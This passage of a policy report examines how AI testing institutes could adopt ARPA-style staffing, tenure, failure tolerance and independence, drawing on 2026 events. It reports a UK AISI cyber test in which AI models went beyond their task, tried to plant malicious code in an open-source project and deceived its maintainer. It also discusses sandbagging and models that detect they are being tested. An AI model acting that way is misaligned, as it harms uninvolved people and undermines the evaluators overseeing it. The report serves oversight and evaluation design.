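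A university that lends someone to the government benefits from what that person learns there, but a safety institute faces a risk when its staff leave with inside knowledge. A tester who moves to an AI company could explain what the institute looks for, and the company could train its next model to do well on that. A confidentiality agreement would protect the test questions but not the tester's general sense of what worries the institute. With short terms, more people would leave with this knowledge each year, so the institute would have to replace its hidden questions more often, which makes scores harder to compare.

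### Coming from the companies and going back

Experts have a conflict of interest when they judge organizations they came from and expect to return to. NSF has long had a version of this problem. According to NSF OIG's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015), rotators help decide which proposals to fund and then return to their home institutions, many of which compete for NSF's money. The American Institute of Physics reports that rotators' potential conflicts are one reason the program has come under more scrutiny.

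According to Kolympiris and colleagues, NSF bars rotators from applying for its grants while they work there and from handling proposals by recent collaborators. Some restrictions continue after they leave. These rules are workable at NSF because its rotators came from about 400 institutions between 2004 and 2014, so someone without a connection can usually take over a proposal.

An AI safety institute deals with only a handful of leading developers, and many of the best-qualified testers have worked for one of them. If six of an institute's ten cyber testers came from the same company, and the institute barred them from testing that company's models, only four could test what might be the most capable model in the world.

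Staff at the American center are federal employees, so federal ethics rules usually keep new hires out of matters involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, though the agency can make exceptions. That year would be a third of a three-year term but a fifth of a five-year one. A criminal law, Section 208 of Title 18, also generally bars employees from official matters that would affect a company in which they own shares or with which they are negotiating a job. In Britain, the civil service's Business Appointment Rules can delay a departing official's move to a company, or limit their work there, for up to two years.

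Staff members' future employers probably create a bigger conflict of interest than their past ones. Permanent staff also leave for AI companies, but under fixed terms everyone eventually has to look for work. With three-year terms, a third of the staff are in their final year at any time. It isn't clear how this would bias them, since a tester hoping for a job might go easy on a company or might try to impress it by finding a serious fault. Either way, outsiders would have reason to doubt the finding.

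An institute could take testers off a company's models as soon as they start talking to that company about a job, and pay them to wait before they join it. UK AISI's top salary for staff below its senior leaders is £145,000, so six months' pay is at most £72,500 for each of them. If 33 people left each year and all waited six months on that pay, the cost would be about £2.4 million, less than 4% of the institute's £66 million budget. The actual cost would be lower, because many would earn less or leave for jobs that didn't require a wait. An unpaid wait would save this money but might put off the people short terms are supposed to attract.

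### Two American directors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead what was then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, was out of the role within days.

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the administration asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out after four days. Unnamed sources told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the Commerce Department picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

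The administration was in an open dispute with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

Burns would have had a conflict of interest, because the center tests Anthropic's models and a director cannot easily step aside from everything that involves one of the main developers. But his career was public, and the department chose him anyway. If the Post's account is right, the dispute with Anthropic may have mattered more than any fear of biased testing. A government that rules out everyone who has worked for a leading AI company will have few technically qualified candidates left.

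The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who, unlike Burns, had spent most of his recent career in and around government research. Fall had been acting director of ARPA-E during the first Trump administration, before running the Energy Department's Office of Science (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). So the American center briefly had a leader who had run an ARPA-style agency.

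Fall's resignation became public on July 20, three months after he started. NDTV reported that the administration had not explained it. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But the department's April statement to Mitchell called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without mentioning a time limit.

Arvind Raman became acting head of the center while still running its parent agency, NIST, which he had directed since June 30. The department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. The department still had not named one sixteen weeks later, when ABC News published its November report on the center.

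None of these reports shows how the changes affected the center's tests. But a director who stays three months cannot see an ARPA-E-style program through its design stage. Companies that share unreleased models with the center may also wonder whether the next director will keep the last one's promises.

### A time limit is not a guarantee

Neither Burns nor Fall came close to serving a three-year term, so their departures are weak evidence about whether such terms work. They do show that a time limit does not protect anyone from early removal. An ARPA program manager's term mainly sets the latest date for leaving, and a superior may still be able to remove the manager sooner. A guaranteed term also limits the reasons for removing someone before that date.

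For a researcher developing new tests, a fixed term's time limit probably matters more than its job guarantee, because the limit brings in new ideas and creates urgency. The guarantee matters more for a director. Suppose an institute finds a serious danger in a model from a company that the government is eager to promote. If a minister can dismiss the director at will, the director could be fired the same week for publishing the finding. If the director had three years of a guaranteed term left, the minister would have to wait or show good cause for a dismissal.

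A director who wants a second term has a reason to please the minister as their first term ends, so a single term of five years or more would protect independence better than a renewable three-year term, but it would also make a mediocre director hard to replace. The law could allow dismissal for neglect or misconduct, but not for publishing an unwelcome result.

In the United States, such a guarantee may not hold up, given the Supreme Court's June decision on the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. The rule for the Pentagon's weapons tester, which only requires the president to explain a dismissal to Congress, is weaker but may be easier to defend. Such a rule might not have saved Burns's job, but it would have required the administration to put one account of his departure on the record.

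## Which failures can a testing institute accept?

A program manager at an ARPA-style agency can run a program that fails and still leave with a good reputation. The agencies tolerate failure because a rare success can justify the money spent on everything else. If an agency funds ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%.

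By the same arithmetic, if an institute tests ten dangerous AI models and each test independently has a 10% chance of missing the danger, the institute has a 65% chance of missing at least one. A research agency may need only one success, but a single dangerous model that the institute misses may do great harm. To bring the chance of any miss down to 5%, the institute would need tests that miss only about one danger in 200.

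An institute that does research as well as testing can fail in four ways:

| Failure | Who bears the loss | How the institute finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea does not work | The funder, up to the money and time it committed | The project misses its targets |
| A missed danger | Anyone the model later harms, and officials who relied on the report | Often only after someone misuses the model |
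| A false alarm | The developer at first, then the institute's credibility | Someone repeats the test |
| Harm caused by testing | Possibly outsiders who never agreed to take part | Monitoring, or a complaint |

Only a failed research idea has a cost that the institute can cap in advance.

### Why researchers need room to fail

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso models a worker who has two chances to succeed. Each time, the worker chooses between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one whose success rate is unknown. The new method looks worse at first, but if it works once, it is probably the better of the two.

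Some invented numbers show the problem. The familiar method works half the time. The new one has a 35% chance of working every time and otherwise never works. Two attempts with the familiar method produce one success on average. A worker who starts with the new method, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, can expect

0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 successes.

The employer should therefore want the worker to try the new method. But if the worker is fired for failing on the first attempt, the familiar method yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 successes on average and the new one only 0.35 × 2 = 0.7, so a sensible worker will stick with the familiar method.

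Manso concludes that an employer who wants exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure, and save the largest rewards for long-term success. Tolerance alone is not enough, because the worker in the model can also do nothing, and may choose that if they are safe whatever happens. Job security and prompt feedback also help encourage exploration.

Manso tested the idea with Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), which compares two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints a scientist for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets the scientist switch from an unpromising line of work to another. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project disappoints may not get another grant.

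Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared how output changed over time for 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from their earlier record and gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the appointees.

They estimate that the appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointees also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. People taking bigger risks would be expected to have both more hits and more flops, and the appointees' papers also shifted toward newer topics.

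The study cannot show that tolerance of failure caused the results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also gave its scientists more money, more freedom and better feedback, and its name may have attracted citations. It did not choose scientists at random, so its selectors may have seen promise that the earlier records didn't show. The scientists were also already among the best in their fields, so a new AI safety institute could not assume that average researchers would use the same freedom equally well.

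### How ARPA agencies limit a failure

ARPA-style agencies check researchers' progress during a project by setting milestones, which are results that a team must show by a given date. At a "go/no-go" review, a team that has missed an important milestone may lose funding for its next phase.

Stopping weak projects early pays for more attempts. Take projects that each cost £1 million a year for three years and have a 10% chance of success. With £30 million, an agency can fund ten of them to the end. Now add a review after the first year that recognizes half the doomed projects and never stops a good one. The average cost of a project falls to

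£1 million + £2 million × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = £2.1 million,

so the same budget covers 14 projects. The chance of at least one success rises from 65% to 77%.

That gain depends on the quality of the review. If the review also stops one good project in five, the chance of at least one success across 14 projects is only 69%, and most of the gain is lost. Reviewers are probably most likely to stop unusual projects by mistake, since these may take longer to show progress that reviewers recognize.

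ARPA-E has extended projects more often than it has cut them, so its directors seem to worry more about stopping a project too soon than too late. They may have wanted to give slow but promising teams a fair chance or found it hard to admit that they had chosen badly. Nobody can tell without knowing how the canceled projects would have turned out.

Early termination also has a drawback under Manso's theory, which predicts that people who expect to lose their funding after a first failure will avoid new methods. The agencies solve only part of this problem, because their managers can take risks but their research teams have good reason to promise milestones they know they can reach.

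A safety institute could do better with its own employees, because it can end their project without ending their jobs. It could close a weak project after three months and let the same people start another, which would combine ARPA's early reviews with the security of a Howard Hughes appointment. For outside grants, it could promise not to count an honestly reported negative result against a team's next application.

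### Making failure intelligible

Adam Russell argues that an agency should not only tolerate failure but also organize its work so that it can learn from what goes wrong. Russell, an anthropologist who worked at IARPA and DARPA and temporarily led ARPA-H as it started up in 2022, calls this "intelligible failure" in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, a 2023 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

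Deciding which failures to accept depends on distinguishing technical failures from mistakes. In a technical failure, a team carries out a sensible plan and finds that the idea doesn't work. A mistake comes from carelessness or low standards, and may leave no way to know whether the idea was any good. An agency with no technical failures may be making the mistake of taking too little risk. According to Russell, the unofficial consensus is that between 5% and 30% of an ARPA's programs should succeed.

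Russell wants agencies to record how likely program managers think their programs are to succeed, and later to examine what went right and wrong. The forecasts would show whether an agency takes the risks it says it takes. If managers give each of 20 projects a 20% chance of success, about four should succeed. If none do, the forecasts were probably too optimistic, since accurate forecasts would lead to that result only about 1% of the time. If 12 succeed, the agency is choosing much safer projects than it thinks.

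Few agencies volunteer for this, because published failure rates invite criticism and an agency whose staff all leave within a few years has few people to defend it. Russell calls the whole argument a prediction, because nobody has good data on what makes an ARPA succeed.

The lesson for an AI safety institute is to decide before a project starts what a failure would mean. For example, a team might try to detect "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If the team tries its detector on only one large model and the detector fails, the idea may be wrong, the model may have been too large, or the model may not have been sandbagging. If the team instead trains small and large models to sandbag and tries the detector on all of them, the pattern of failures will point to the cause. Comparing several methods on the same models also helps, as AISI has done with ten methods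 of detecting sandbagging.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Manso's theory assumes that the employer eventually finds out whether the worker succeeded. An employer can usually tell whether a prototype works, but a test that misses a danger gives the same result as a test of a safe model. An institute cannot forgive early misses and reward later accuracy if it doesn't know which of its reassuring reports were wrong.

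A testing institute can learn something about how well its testers find dangers by planting some for them to find, as NIST did with trojans for IARPA. But real dangers may be harder to spot than planted ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. A tester who stops looking too soon will set that bound too low.

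Anthropic had a miss of this sort when it searched its own records for incidents. It checked about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July 2026 disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The search could not have revealed this gap by itself. Staff found the set in August while gathering records requested by METR, an independent evaluation organization. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

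Running more than one test reduces misses but increases false alarms. If two independent tests each miss 10% of dangerous models, both will miss only 1%, which cuts the chance of at least one miss in ten dangerous models from 65% to about 10%. But if each test also wrongly flags 5% of safe models, the chance of at least one false alarm across ten safe models rises from 40% with one test to 64% with two.

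The improvement also disappears if both tests have the same blind spot. If every test fails whenever a model recognizes that it is being tested, the institute will either catch all the dangers or miss them all, and a second test of the same kind will add nothing. Its safety claims will be only as good as those tests, a general warning given in Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). There are already signs of this problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI study of why AI models attack people outside a test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it was too aware that they were simulations. They also think that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 may have behaved better than earlier models partly because it more often suspected an alignment test.

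A simple rule shows how many false alarms an institute should accept in exchange for fewer misses. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worthwhile if the expected cost of silence is greater:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the institute should warn whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. In the earlier example of three testers, a lone tester's warning meant a 26% chance of danger, well above that threshold. After a colleague tried and failed to repeat the result, the chance fell to about 4%, low enough to withdraw the warning.

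A weakness of the rule is that F grows with use. Officials who have acted on several mistaken warnings may ignore the next one, and a developer who has needlessly delayed a release may be slower to offer access. An institute should therefore count how many of its warnings turn out to be wrong. If none ever do, it is probably waiting too long to issue them.

Models can also make a false alarm hard to recognize. If a model does something harmful in a simulation after remarking that nothing there is real, it might still behave well with real people. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat the harmful behavior as important evidence, because models sometimes mistake reality for a simulation, as UK AISI had just learned firsthand.

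### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a UK AISI test put people outside the institute at risk. The institute was comparing a new practice network with an existing one, and did 122 runs on them with seven models. It gave the models open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Both choices were common in such tests.

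In ten of the runs, models went beyond their task and acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that some attempts came close to succeeding and that alert people, not technical barriers, stopped them.

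The institute had prepared for a different danger. In March it had released tests for whether AI agents can break out of a "sandbox", the sealed environment in which testers run them. In July the agents used an internet connection that the testers had deliberately given them, and none broke out.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models, and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The task was also very hard, and in some runs an error made it appear unsolvable within the rules. But models misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with modern safety training needed that instruction.

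The behavior began on July 25. The institute noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The quick response limited the damage, but going three days without noticing the behavior was a serious failure that monitoring designed for the test itself might have prevented.

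Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Even a much rarer fault would matter over many runs. If each run had only a 0.5% chance of affecting an outsider, the chance that at least one of 122 runs did so would be 46%. An institute that runs thousands of tests therefore cannot rely on models behaving well most of the time.

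### Disclosure and investigation

AISI notified GitHub, the platform that hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted. AISI published its account on August 4, a week after discovering the problem. A longer technical report, 35 pages according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, named five factors that may have contributed.

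The institute then searched old transcripts for earlier incidents it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also worked with Anthropic to find out why the model had acted as it did, and each organization published its own analysis in October. UK AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so neither was disinterested, and UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

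For UK AISI's analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the task from just before Mythos 5's most serious action. This time another program imitated the outside world, so nothing the model did could reach a real person. The model worked from a summary of its earlier progress, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In separate trials, they asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

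As the evidence mounted, Mythos 5 more often answered, correctly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when left to continue, it attacked just as often, including in every trial with all 16 additions. Even when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 trials. Six of the seven models compared this way frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

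An institute that only questioned these models about right and wrong would have missed the danger. The result also suggests that clearer instructions would not have been enough to protect outsiders. However, the researchers put their instructions in the model's summary, and a model might pay more attention to an instruction in its original task.

UK AISI built a new test from the episode, with 100 simulated scenarios that measure whether a model will attack people unconnected with its task. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. By Russell's standard, the institute learned a great deal from what went wrong. This was possible because it had kept full transcripts and was willing to publish parts of them.

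Still, learning from a failure does not mean the risk was acceptable. The models' behavior was a surprising discovery, but leaving a powerful agent unmonitored on the open internet was a mistake. The institute's report says the behavior surfaced in "a controlled evaluation", which is hard to reconcile with its reaching people who did not know a test was under way. When an ARPA program manager backs a bad idea, the agency loses its own money, but this experiment affected a software maintainer who had not agreed to it and stood to gain nothing from it.

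### What the institute changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. New monitoring can block out-of-bounds actions while a test is running. The institute also redesigned its tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and it checks that each task can be solved within the rules. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that the changes were in place, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and that most testing could resume.

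The principle behind these changes, as AISI (2026) put it later that month, is that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) similarly recommends that testers work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, give it few permissions, and practice shutting it down. It also warns against relying only on instructions or on a model's built-in safeguards.

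Developers may impose their own conditions. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review how outsiders test its models, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. That is reasonable after what happened, but it gives a company more say over how an institute examines its products. If a developer refuses internet access for a test that needs it, the institute should report the restriction, because the model may be capable of more than the test could show.

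Making a test safer can also make it more likely to miss dangers. An agent with restricted internet access may fail at a task that a real attacker's agent could do. The institute could copy the relevant parts of the internet into a closed network, but the model might detect the test if the copy is poor. When a realistic test needs a live connection, some risk to outsiders may remain, and a team leader should not be able to accept that risk alone.

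The pause also meant that for about two months UK AISI did not run the cyber tests it considered riskiest, which are probably among the most informative about dangerous models, while developers kept releasing models. An institute could prepare for such a gap by agreeing in advance that a partner abroad will take over its most urgent tests. UK AISI and the American center already work together closely enough to have published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities in 2026. The partner would need its own secure test environment, because using the one that had just failed would spread the problem.

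## Who should be able to direct the institute?

The directors of ARPA-style agencies answer to politicians, even though people often call the agencies independent. They are mostly free of middle management. ARPA-E's director reports directly to the energy secretary, and Azoulay and colleagues note that DARPA also has a reputation for reporting "to the top", although its director formally answers to an under secretary. A safety institute that copied this arrangement would be free from direction by most officials but would work very closely with one or two.

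The arrangement goes back to DARPA's founding. One argument for creating the agency was that rivalry among the armed services had let the Soviet Union reach space first. The Defense Department therefore kept it separate from the services, and after some early criticism the agency avoided hiring program managers from them. Its closeness to the secretary of defense protected it from other parts of the department that might want its money or projects.

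The drawback is that the agency's work changes with its leaders. During the Vietnam War, ARPA moved away from long-term research and toward military applications. Under Tony Tether, who took over DARPA in 2001, the share of its funding that went to academic researchers fell by half, although the total stayed the same. The change may have deprived the country of some inventions, but it gave nobody a reason to doubt the results of the work DARPA did fund. If a secretary tells a research agency to prefer batteries to biofuels, that preference doesn't affect whether the batteries work.

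A testing institute is more exposed to political pressure because its findings are its product. If a minister persuades it to call an unsafe model safe, most readers have no way to discover the mistake. Even without an order, a minister's request for one more round of checks could delay a warning until after the model's release, and a director who needs the minister's support for next year's budget may soften a report without being asked.

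Some political direction is legitimate. Elected ministers should be able to tell an institute to study cyberattacks before chemistry, since that is a decision about public priorities, but they should not decide what the tests found. Setting priorities is hard to separate completely from deciding findings, because a government that has its institute test only foreign models will never learn from it of a fault in a domestic one. So the institute also needs to be able to start some investigations without permission.

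### What the statutes protect

Under the U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy* (2017), the president appoints ARPA-E's director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the energy secretary. The Energy Department must request the agency's money separately from the rest of its budget, and Congress must appropriate it separately, into a fund that the director administers. The amendments listed in the U.S. Code through 2020 did not change whom the director reports to. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that Congress meant the agency to be relatively autonomous within the department.

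ARPA-E's statute does not give the director a fixed term or stop the secretary of energy from giving the director orders. The agency's separate budget offers more protection because it makes it hard for a secretary to quietly move the money to another office. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed closing the agency, but Congress kept funding it.

A National Academies committee that reviewed ARPA-E again in 2026 found its organization and operations "central to its success" (Lowry 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). That supports the design for a research funder, but it is not evidence that the same design would protect a testing institute, because ARPA-E rarely produces a finding that a secretary would want to change.

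Britain put more distance between ARIA and ministers. The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) makes the agency a separate legal body with a board whose members must mostly come from outside its staff. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and then only if both Houses of Parliament approve. Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021) quotes the government's explanation that ambitious research "requires patience". The government appointed the first chief executive, but the science secretary can now block or remove an executive only on national-security grounds.

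These protections have gaps. The secretary can remove the chair on any grounds the secretary considers appropriate, and the chair appoints the executives. The Act allows the government to fund ARIA but does not require it to, so a hostile government could stop funding the agency without dissolving it, or ask Parliament to repeal the Act. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how the agency and the science department work together, is subject to instructions from the department, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury "where appropriate".

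The ARIA Act lets the secretary of state direct ARIA's work whenever the secretary considers it "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". ARIA must comply, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the direction. This clause would cause particular trouble if Parliament copied it for a safety institute. It is probably a narrow exception for ARIA, which funds research in many fields, but it would cover most of the important work at an institute that mainly studies cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A better clause might let a minister order the institute to keep dangerous details secret, but not to change or drop a conclusion.

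HSARPA, the Department of Homeland Security's version of DARPA, has a reputation as a copy that lacked DARPA's authority. Bonvillian counts it among DARPA's "clones" in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*. Its director's rank cannot fully explain its disappointing record. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 placed the director under the department's under secretary for science and technology, but DARPA's director also answers to an under secretary.

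The two agencies also did different work. David Bolka, then HSARPA's director, said that only about 10% of HSARPA's work was comparable to DARPA's and that the agency's name was "a little bit of an unfortunate title", according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security research agency has lofty vision* (2004). People involved in HSARPA told Joshua Elliott, the former DARPA manager, that it suffered from the lack of a clear mission. HSARPA is weak evidence about how a reporting line affects an agency, because it differed from DARPA in so many other ways.

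Neither the British nor the American safety institute has the statutory protection of ARPA-E or ARIA:

| | ARPA-E | ARIA | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Act of Parliament | Ministers' decision | Commerce Department's decision |
| Answers to | Energy secretary | Its own board, with the science department as sponsor | Science department | NIST and the commerce secretary, and reportedly White House officials |
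| Money | Separate appropriation from Congress | Government grants, which may carry conditions | Science department's budget | Up to $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026 |
| Who could close it | Congress | Parliament at any time, or ministers from 2032 with both Houses' approval | Ministers | Probably the commerce secretary |

### The American center and the White House

CAISI is a small office that answers to a growing number of officials. It is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

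According to the same report, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the administration's decisions on AI. That month President Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI.

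An Associated Press story in November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It isn't clear whether this was the October plan in practice or something separate.

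Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that someone might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The administration's policy gives it a possible motive to protect the industry. When the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and as of early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. If the center found that a company had broken its promises, the finding would go first to an administration that had promoted the accord.

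Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both, since its $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A warning about a model's hacking abilities might also do more good if it reached the national cyber director the same day instead of first passing through NIST and the Commerce Department. And a company may be less likely to refuse a test it knows the White House wants.

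The British experience gives some support to the hopeful view. UK AISI published faults in leading companies' models even while Jade Leung was also advising the prime minister. It also published an account of its own failure in July. But UK AISI publishes regularly, so outsiders might notice if a minister suppressed a report. CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its research, which removes that check. British ministers may also find it easier to accept bad news about AI models because most of the companies the institute tests are American, whereas the White House has promised to keep the United States ahead in AI.

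None of these reports describes the White House changing a finding. But an informal reporting line is a bad arrangement even if no one abuses it, because when a report is late, Congress can't easily tell whether the acting director, the commerce secretary or a White House adviser held it up. A written rule could let White House officials request tests and receive urgent warnings at the same time as the commerce secretary, but bar them from editing or delaying findings. The center would keep most of the speed and influence that supporters of the move want.

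### The bill to put the center into law

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032.

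Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget but did not want the question to endanger the bill. Twenty million dollars would double the center's current funding, but it is less than a quarter of the $84 million annual minimum in IFP's broader plan.

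Congress also has to provide the money through a separate appropriation, because an authorization only permits spending up to a set amount. Congress authorized $300 million for ARPA-E's first year, fiscal 2008, but provided no funding until 2009.

The bill had made little progress by the autumn. As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte has also worked with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would put the center into law and override many state AI laws. Combining the two might attract more votes, but the center's future would then depend on the much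 more contentious question of whether to override state laws.

Putting the center into law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close it or, as Lutnick did in 2025, change its purpose. This would not necessarily protect what the center reports, so Congress could also require it to send lawmakers the same text it sends the secretary, as the law already requires of the Pentagon's weapons tester. Congress could also give the center a separate budget, like ARPA-E's, which would be particularly useful because the center's parent agency has many other things to pay for.

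### What companies can withhold

An institute fully independent of ministers would still need companies to cooperate, because access to models is largely voluntary under the British and American agreements. A developer can refuse a test, limit what the testers see, or hand over a model too late for them to finish in time. If a test takes two weeks and the institute gets the model five days before release, it must either issue an incomplete report or report after the public has started using the model.

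If developers choose which models the institute tests, its reports can mislead people even when every one is correct. Suppose developers build 20 models in a year and four are seriously dangerous. If they submit all 16 safe models but only two of the dangerous ones, officials who see only the reports will think that two in 18 models, or 11%, are dangerous, when the true share is 20%. The institute could reduce this problem by telling officials which models it asked for and did not get.

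Dependence on companies may also affect what the institute reports about the models it does test. Let B be the benefit of publishing a damaging finding, q the chance that the developer responds by withdrawing access, and L the loss if it does. An institute that thought only about its total usefulness would publish if

B > q × L.

Suppose publishing the finding is worth as much as three ordinary tests, and the institute would lose the equivalent of 12 tests if the developer stopped cooperating. At a 30% chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 3.6 tests, so the institute would do better to keep quiet. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is 1.2 tests, so it should publish. A good director would refuse to suppress a serious danger on these grounds, but might still be tempted to tone down the wording. The temptation is unusually strong in AI because there are so few leading developers that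 losing the cooperation of any one of them would do the institute a lot of harm.

Companies have reasons not to cut off a government tester just after a bad report. They want to know about faults in their models, and retaliating would look like an admission. Governments can also press a company through contracts or export controls. But ministers control those tools, so a tester that relies on them to reduce its dependence on companies becomes more dependent on ministers.

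A company can also gain influence by supporting the institute that tests its models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the American center more money and support. OpenAI may be sincere, and the center does need the money, but a director who knows that a company's lobbying helped secure funding for staff has another reason to avoid offending that company. A budget fixed for several years would weaken that influence.

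### Access by law

The European Commission has powers that the British and American institutes lack. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer's documents don't give it enough information to judge whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. If a developer refuses access, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

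The Act greatly reduces q from the earlier example, since a developer can no longer punish a bad report by ending all access. But it generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission's power is therefore clearest after release, when a warning is less useful. The voluntary agreements are formally weaker but can give testers access earlier.

Companies that cooperate voluntarily can also do more than the law requires. Anthropic helped UK AISI investigate why Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders, and Anthropic's engineers knew things about the model that no testing institute could have worked out alone. A company that expects a fine is more likely to send documents through its lawyers and answer only the questions it has to. The Commission may also have to defend its conclusions in court, which could make it slower to issue early warnings based on incomplete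 evidence.

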